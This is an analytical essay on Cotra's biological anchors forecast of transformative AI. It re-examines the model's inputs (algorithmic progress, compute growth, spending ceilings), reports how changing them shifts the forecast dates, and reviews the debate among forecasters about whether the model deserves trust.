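The measured rate of algorithmic progress is evidence against Cotra's caps on it. Cotra counted algorithmic gains from 2020. At threefold a year, they would have passed the 2-OOM cap for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors in early 2024 and reached the medium-horizon anchor's 3-OOM cap in 2026. Counting from 2020 also makes the forecast earlier, because the measured rate gives 2.4 OOMs by 2025, while Cotra's gives 0.6. With gains counted from 2020 and no cap, correcting the algorithmic trend alone puts the median in 2035, and correcting all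 three trends puts it in 2032.

### A test on Davidson's model

Crox's update is the only published test that separates the effect of faster growth from that of a lower compute requirement. It uses Davidson's takeoff model, in which AI speeds up its own development, rather than Cotra's spreadsheet. Its dates are for full automation of the economy, which the model's default scenario puts in 2040. The median of the model's simulations is 2043.

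| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold | Late 2034 |
| The requirement falls from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement has the larger effect. It moves the forecast date eight years earlier by itself and about six years earlier when growth is already fast. Faster growth moves the date between five and six years earlier by itself and between three and four years earlier when the requirement is already low. Each change has a smaller effect once the other is in place, as the date-shift formula implies.

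Only the growth change comes from measured trends. Crox got the lower requirement by guessing that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI researchers' work. Those systems had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, and in Davidson's model automating all tasks takes about 6 orders of magnitude more than automating 1% of them, which leads to a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox supported the guess with a METR test in which the best models matched human researchers who had worked for about four hours, and considered it defensible but more debatable than the growth figures. A conservative scenario, in which the models could automate 1% and the remaining tasks were more spread out in difficulty, gave a requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP and a date in the mid-2030s.

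Davidson's model gives AGI in late 2034 when Crox enters only the measured trends. Alexander's summary reports 2030 as the result of entering those trends, but that date is Crox's average over several scenarios that also lower the requirement.

### How much growth Cotra expected

Alexander's review gives 3.6-fold a year both as the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected and as the measured growth in physical compute. Multiplying the measured growth by threefold algorithmic progress gives 10.7-fold a year.

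The first use doesn't fit the models, because Cotra's defaults give 2.3-fold growth a year and Crox gives 2.5-fold for Davidson's original settings. By the date-shift formula, growth of 3.6-fold a year would put Cotra's median around 2041, about a decade before the published median.

The 3.6 may be a mistake, or it may be an average that includes years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to rise much faster. Spending must grow 2.5-fold a year to go from about $10 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, and improvements in chips and algorithms raise that to a little over fourfold. An average over years before and after 2025 could easily come to 3.6. But 3.6 would still be the wrong number for explaining the median, which depends mostly on the decades after 2025.

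Estimates of the measured total growth also differ, but this matters much less. Alexander's figure is 10.7-fold a year and Crox's is 12-fold, while Epoch AI's latest figure of fivefold for physical compute gives 15-fold with the same algorithmic rate. All three would close a 9-OOM gap in 2032 or 2033, within about a year of each other.

### How fast algorithms have really improved

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a 6.4-fold to 1.8-fold reduction in compute a year.

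Ho later described several weaknesses of this estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). For example, the estimate assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could lower the growth rate by a factor of up to nine, or raise it.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the same gain, about 22,000-fold over the period, by testing individual innovations. They trained small language models, replaced newer components with older ones and measured how much more compute each version needed. Together, the tested changes reduced compute by less than tenfold, and other innovations from the literature added less than another tenfold. Because the savings overlapped, the combined model achieved a 7.9-fold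 saving, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

The missing gains seem to come from innovations that help more as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the largest runs of 2023, their results account for a 3,360-fold gain since the LSTM. On a log scale, 88% of this gain comes from the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla finding about how much data a network of a given size needs. This is a long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the trend they followed puts the largest runs at about 10²³.

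Cotra's model measures progress from the methods of 2020, which already included transformers, introduced in 2017. Their growing advantage over LSTMs therefore should not count again as progress. Dividing the 3,360-fold total gain by the 352-fold gain from switching to transformers leaves about 9.5-fold between 2017 and 2023, or 1.5-fold a year, which is much closer to Cotra's 1.3 than to 3. But this estimate excludes better training data and improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching models to reason at length.

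*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the agreement among estimates near threefold is an accident, because they measure different things:

- The rate of 8.4 months per halving mixes new ideas with the growing advantage of Transformers at larger scales.
- A guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, probably includes engineering work that keeps larger clusters of chips running efficiently. Forecasters already count those chips as compute.
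- A second 2025 paper by Gundlach's group found threefold a year for the cost of running a finished model. Small models that learn from the outputs of larger ones may explain most of that.

The post estimates that, excluding the Transformer itself, core training algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018. That is about 30% a year, the rate Cotra forecast. Its author has no experience training language models and asks readers for corrections, but the figure is close to what remains of Gundlach and colleagues' total.

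A forecast of TAI needs a wider definition, since anything that cuts the FLOP needed for a fixed result brings the date forward. The post's example shows how much the definition matters. Nanochat, a small open-source model, matches OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2. The post attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6-fold), better algorithms (5-fold), more efficient use of the chips (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). Algorithms and data together give a 40-fold saving over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year, which is the rate Cotra had before she lowered it.

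Other estimates are far higher than threefold. In December 2025 Aaron Scher published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks and tracked the smallest training run that reached each level. The compute required fell 16-fold a year at the median level and almost 60-fold in a weighted average, with individual levels ranging from twofold to about 30,000-fold. One commenter objected that two models with inefficient training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Other objections remain, because developers tune newer models to the benchmarks, and the training figure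 leaves out the extra compute that models use to answer when they reason at length.

Catching up is also easier than being first, because a later developer can train on a stronger model's outputs and knows that the goal is achievable. Cotra's model estimates when someone can first afford to train TAI, with no stronger model to learn from, so Scher's rates are too high to use in it. Scher draws the same distinction between catching up and progress at the frontier.

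*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another paper by Ho's group, combined scores from many benchmarks and estimated a rate of about sixfold a year. That figure depends on how capabilities rise with compute, which the paper estimated using only 12 models, all versions of Meta's Llama. Ho's best guess in 2026, which includes gains made after the main training run, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

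The next table shows the median year that each estimate implies. The calculations keep Cotra's spending and chip trends, count algorithmic progress from 2025 and remove the caps on it. With the 3-OOM cap in place, every rate above hers gives a median of 2052.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain a year | Median | Change from 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core training algorithms since 2018 | 1.3× | 2052 | Under 1 year later |
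| Gundlach and colleagues, without the switch to Transformers | Pre-training, 2017 to 2023 | 1.5× | 2047 | 4 years earlier |
| Nanochat example | Algorithms and data, 2019 to 2026 | 1.7× | 2044 | 7 years earlier |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 2038 | 13 years earlier |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores, mostly pre-training | 6× | 2034 | 17 years earlier |
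| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training | 10× | 2032 | 19 years earlier |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Catching up with existing models | 16× to 60× | 2031 to 2029 | 20 to 22 years earlier |

Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress matters most at the low end of the range. Going from 1.3-fold to threefold a year moves the median 14 years earlier, and going from threefold to tenfold moves it another five. The fastest rows also assume years of progress at a pace nobody has observed for long. At tenfold a year, algorithms would have to supply seven orders of magnitude by 2032.

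Cotra's rate was probably too low under any definition that includes data. The size of the error is much less certain than it would seem from a single figure of threefold, and correcting it could shift the median by anywhere from a few years to nearly twenty.

### Whether spending is near its ceiling

Cotra caps spending on one training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which is about $250 billion in 2026. Grok 4 cost about a five-hundredth of that. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run will reach the cap around 2030. At the older rate of 2.4-fold a year, it will do so around 2032. Under Cotra's default assumptions, it does so in 2047.

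The companies' total spending is much closer to the ceiling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. A single run that used that entire budget would have cost about a fifth of the ceiling. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

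Companies spread their compute budgets across many uses. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million to train, about 6% of the $7 billion the company spent on compute in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, smaller models and serving customers. At that share, a $250 billion run would require a yearly compute budget of more than $4 trillion. A company that expected to train TAI might well commit a larger share to one run, which is the situation Cotra's ceiling describes.

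Industry investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of world output and 3% of US GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry because they started with a small share, probably 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry. To sustain fourfold growth, investment would then have to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

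Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI found in October 2026. Epoch AI also expects longer training runs to stop helping soon, because runs will reach about nine months around 2027 and extending them further would not make economic sense.

Spending on a single run could therefore level off well below 1% of GDP. If it stopped at 0.1%, the median would move from 2035 to between 2036 and 2037, assuming all three measured trends and no cap on algorithmic progress. With Cotra's slower rate of algorithmic progress, the same change would delay the median by more than three years. The spending ceiling matters less when algorithmic progress is fast, provided that this progress continues after spending stops growing.

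That proviso may not hold if many algorithmic gains depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only if there is enough training compute to use them, so capabilities would eventually stop improving if compute stopped growing. The paper also offers a more hopeful interpretation, that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scales because compute was growing, and might have found other kinds otherwise.

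Cotra's model multiplies algorithmic progress by growth in physical compute as if the two were independent. With all three measured trends, spending reaches 1% of GDP around 2029, and physical compute then grows 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, it would drop from threefold a year to about 1.3-fold, and the median would move from 2035 to about 2041.

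## Whether so adjustable a model can support a forecast

Cotra's equations have given median dates for transformative AI from about 2030 to after 2090, depending on who chose the inputs. Some critics conclude that the model's output only reflects what its users already believed. Defenders answer that the model helps people state those beliefs, check them and sometimes change them.

Much of the argument took place after a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had long rejected Cotra's method. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) invited readers to dispute his view that Open Philanthropy had reached late dates for AI by invalid reasoning and let those dates steer its grants. The post drew separate comments on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong.

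### Whether intuition picks the inputs

In the LessWrong comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Daniel Kokotajlo recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. Another commenter asked why, if the method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well, he did not admit that the inputs are chosen to fit the intuition. Kokotajlo answered that he thought working with the model had shifted his intuitions, not the reverse, though he found this hard to establish. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said that his own intuitions still play a central role.

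Readers can check how much freedom the inputs leave a forecaster, though not the order in which one person's beliefs changed. Kokotajlo's date depends mainly on a lower compute requirement, the input with the least evidence behind it. The growth rates alone could not have produced that date, because closing Cotra's 9-OOM gap between 2025 and 2030 would take growth of 1.8 OOMs (about 60-fold) a year, and the measured trends combined come to about 16-fold a year.

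Measurement has also narrowed the range of dates that people can get by relying on intuition. At Cotra's growth rates, someone who puts the 2025 gap at 6 OOMs and someone who puts it at 12 get medians at least 16 years apart. With the measured trends, a spending ceiling of 1% of GDP and no cap on algorithmic progress, the same two people get about 2030 and 2040 by hand calculation. The objection is therefore weaker now than it was in 2020, though ten years is still a wide range for a date this close.

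Another commenter compared the model with the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate how many civilisations the galaxy contains. Drake's original estimates ran from 1,000 to 100 million, but the commenter saw no mistake in the equation and thought that Cotra's model, too, needed only better inputs. The comparison seems to help the critics more, because the Drake equation is true almost by definition and still can't support an estimate while some of its factors are unknown. Cotra's model supports a forecast better only to the extent that people can measure its factors.

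### Whether social pressure settled the answer

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's retrospective suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed the forecast in advance. If Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, the commenter argued, some other input would have changed to keep the date respectable. The commenter attributed this to ordinary motivated reasoning, not deceit. Yudkowsky similarly charged that Open Philanthropy as a whole had not seen how hard it is to keep beliefs about AI free from what pleases funders and friends.

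Scott Alexander replied that he believed this less after looking into it. He argued that Cotra had little freedom with the input for algorithmic progress because only one study was available, and that even rounding its figure up instead of down would have left the forecast far too late. The arithmetic supports him. A halving time of 13 months, which the study reported for optimisation software, gives a median of about 2042 without a cap on algorithmic progress and about 2052 with Cotra's cap.

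The commenter then pointed to the 2022 revision, which shortened the forecast without simply raising the rate of algorithmic progress. The revision shows that, in 2020, a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date. It doesn't show that Cotra chose another version because of pressure, and the commenter did not claim that it did. Cotra attributed most of the revision to further thought and conversation rather than events, so social influence could have played a part, but she made it before ChatGPT came out and before opinion shifted most.

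The cap undermines the claim that inputs were adjusted to produce a respectable answer. With the cap in place, even using the measured rate of algorithmic progress would not have changed the median, so nobody would have needed to adjust anything else to preserve the date.

It is also unclear whether the pressure was toward earlier or later dates. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, answered Yudkowsky with the results of an exercise he ran in 2017 at the university's Future of Humanity Institute, in which eight participants gave median dates for AGI of 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. However, a LessWrong commenter described a private talk in 2018 whose hosts, close to Open Philanthropy, took early dates seriously but demanded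 confidentiality because they feared drawing others into building AI.

Cotra's spending forecast also counts against the charge. Her figure for the largest run of 2025 was far above what the superforecasters expected even two years later. Someone adjusting inputs to look respectable would probably have lowered that figure first. The commenter conceded that the social-pressure hypothesis is worryingly hard to falsify. If the pressure could have pushed in either direction, it can explain any median after the fact.

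### How far the model narrows a vague belief

Matthew Barnett argues in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that, once a reader allows for uncertainty about the trends, the model hardly narrows a belief that AI is 10 to 100 years away. The comparison below suggests that this is true even without that uncertainty. It treats "10 to 100 years" as an 80% interval counted from 2020, with the probability spread evenly on a log scale.

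| Chance of TAI by | Vague belief of 10 to 100 years | Cotra's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 8% |
| 2036 | 26% | 18% |
| 2050 | 48% | 46% |
| 2100 | 82% | 78% |

The two columns nearly match. Someone who held Barnett's view in 2020 and switched to Cotra's curve would have lowered their chance of TAI in the 2030s and changed almost nothing else.

People disagreed about how far a weak argument should change anyone's view. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a commenter who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, called the approach the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others. The commenter argued that someone who starts with almost no opinion can reasonably move a long way on an error-prone argument, because the first piece of evidence carries the most information. The reply was that shaky arguments exist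 for every date, so finding one for 2050 is little evidence for 2050, and that adding one detailed but unlikely hypothesis to a vague mixture should leave the mixture largely unchanged.

The reply seems right about the 2020 median. The model's advantage over a vague belief appeared only when later data arrived. Someone who thinks AI is 10 to 100 years away has no rule for revising that belief in response to faster algorithmic progress. In Cotra's model, the same data move the median to between 2032 and 2035 once the cap is removed.

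### Reading the model as a bound

Holden Karnofsky accepted most of these criticisms and still found the model useful. TAI will almost certainly not come from one enormous run of trial and error, argues Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He expects narrow systems to earn money, attract data and research, and gradually take on broader work. He contrasts the model with climate models, which try to include every major factor that affects temperature. Cotra's leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. (Kokotajlo had used the same comparison to praise the model, as the nearest thing AI forecasting has to a climate model.)

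Karnofsky therefore used the biological anchors model to judge which probabilities a reasonable person could defend. If Cotra's projected trends held, developers could afford nearly any training run they might plausibly need by 2060, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. Mild surprise would normally mean a probability of 60 to 65% to him, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought anyone making such a large claim bore the burden of proof.

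The table compares his limits with three versions of the model. The figures for 2060 and the entire slower-chips column are hand estimates.

| Chance of TAI by | Karnofsky's own figure | Range he could sympathise with | Cotra's best guess | Chip prices halve every 3.5 years | Cotra's conservative run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | 18% | About 16% | 2% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | About 52% | Just under 50% | About 23% |
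| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% | 78% | About 70% | 60% |

With Barnett's slower chip progress, all of the model's probabilities stay within Karnofsky's range. Cotra considered the conservative run plausible, but only its probability for 2100 is within that range. Its probability for 2060 is just below the range, and its 2% for 2036 is a fifth of the lowest figure Karnofsky could sympathise with. His minimum for 2036 comes partly from outside the model, because he expected profitable AI to attract investment that Cotra's trends left out.

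One of Karnofsky's reasons for confidence about 2100 holds up less well under conservative assumptions than the probability itself. He wrote that by then a project could afford to repeat all the computation of evolution. Barnett pointed out that no project comes close to affording this under the conservative assumptions, and that even under the default settings one only just could. The 60% in the conservative run comes mostly from the less demanding anchors.

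Barnett also thought people confident of TAI before 2100 were treating the evidence as about six times more likely if TAI arrives by then than if it doesn't, while a factor of two seemed right to him. Starting from a probability of 25%, a factor of six gives 67%, which is Karnofsky's figure, and a factor of two gives 40%. Karnofsky could sympathise with either position.

Evidence since then has weakened the upper limits more than the lower ones. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the probability of TAI by 2036 above 50%. With the measured trends and no cap on algorithmic progress, the model puts it slightly above 50%. Karnofsky's limit could still be right, because the model estimates when a training run becomes affordable and he expected other obstacles, but a shortage of computation can no longer justify it.

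### Whether a corrected model has earned trust

In Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, Alexander drew an encouraging lesson for forecasting, because correcting only one or two inputs made the model look prescient six years later. He acknowledged that the anchors may have been close to the right value by luck.

Even leaving aside the cap that a user must also lift, his standard of success needs care. Since TAI has not arrived, he judges the corrected model by its agreement with what forecasters now expect, and those expectations are not independent of Cotra's report. A commenter on the retrospective credited the report with a large influence on many current forecasters, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*. Agreement among people who learned to think about the question from the same model only weakly confirms it.

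One published reply to Alexander rejects the lesson entirely. It compares Cotra's method with a Fermi estimate, in which someone multiplies several rough guesses and hopes the errors partly cancel. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two should leave the answer off by a factor of between four and five. That works only when each guess is roughly right, and the reply argues that Cotra's were not connected to reality at all. Its main example is the evolution anchor, most of which is computation done by nematode worms. Alexander had said that the extreme anchors cancel out. The reply compares this to an economist's growth forecast that includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of help from aliens, and argues that even if those cancelled, a prime minister would distrust the rest of the forecast.

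The nematodes have little effect on the forecast, since removing the evolution anchor and spreading its weight over the other five brings the median forward by about two years. Cotra also meant that anchor as an upper limit, so the comparison with the economist doesn't fit well. The criticism applies better to the compute requirement as a whole. Brain computation, the efficiency multiplier and horizon length are each uncertain by factors of 100 or more, which is far too much for a Fermi estimate. Cotra's distribution reflects this uncertainty by spanning 20 orders of magnitude, but the median that people quoted does not.

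The reply also disputes Alexander's view that no paradigm shift has upset the model. Models now gain ability by reasoning at length before they answer, which uses computation after training. The reply estimates that GPT-5 took less than about one order of magnitude more training compute than GPT-4, whereas earlier generations were two orders of magnitude apart. A commenter answered that long reasoning gave roughly a one-time gain of two years, since it soon costs more than hiring a person. Yudkowsky said that his argument had never required a revolution, and that any innovation that beat Cotra's assumed halving of costs every two years would have broken her calculation.

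By that test, ordinary algorithmic progress broke it, since a threefold improvement each year halves the compute needed every seven or eight months. The two sides are partly arguing about labels. A user can enter almost any speed-up in the spreadsheet as a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so the model's structure is hard to refute, though a particular rate is easy to refute once someone has written it down.

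Another commenter would not have published the median. In 2015 this person had to estimate the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than 1,000. They published a flowchart of possible developments instead of a number.

### What anyone can score before TAI arrives

Barnett had doubted that he had learned much from the model, but he defended its date in a December 2025 reply to Yudkowsky. He argued that Cotra's definition of TAI is demanding because it requires the world economy to more than double within four years of TAI's development, while most economists consider even 6% annual growth implausible this century. Under that definition, he thought a median of about 2050 was still reasonable, and his own median was around 2045.

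This defence depends on Cotra's definition of TAI as software that would cause the acceleration if people used it everywhere it was profitable, which means slow adoption can't delay TAI. Someone who expects TAI in 2045 but human-level AI much sooner must think that, even with human-level AI in use everywhere it was profitable, something such as physical labour would stay scarce and hold growth well below 20% a year. Cotra's compute estimates do not bear on that economic question.

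Another commenter, titotal, made the simpler point that nobody can call a date bad before the event. A LessWrong participant tried to compare Yudkowsky's and Cotra's forecasts anyway. Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and a remark of his from December 2022 implied a median of late 2028. The participant guessed that Cotra's 2020 median for AI able to do this would have been about 2056. If the true date falls after 2042, hers will have been closer. Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things, and that only because people insisted on a direction had he said her dates were too late.

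The inputs can be checked before TAI arrives. Cotra's figure for the largest training run of 2025 was nearly exact, her chip trend was somewhat too slow, and her rate of algorithmic progress was much too low. The compute requirement is harder to check, but each year without TAI tests its lower end. Adjusting Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for threefold yearly algorithmic progress since 2020 gives about 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute. Cotra's default trends reach that level around 2030, by which time her forecast gives TAI an 8% probability. The absence of TAI so far is therefore what she expected, and it is little evidence about the other 92% of her distribution.

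The efficiency multiplier, one part of the requirement, might allow a better test. It relies on the idea that human artefacts lag behind natural ones by a similar factor in many fields. The former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI called the support for this idea small and fragile, and proposed collecting more examples, fixing in advance which measures count, and repeating the comparison with artefacts from 1950 and 2000. The last step would address Schneider-Joseph's objection in *Open Thread 422* that the comparisons do not depend on the date. If it showed that the gap had shrunk steadily in every field, the comparisons could supply a multiplier for a particular year, and users would have less room to choose their own.
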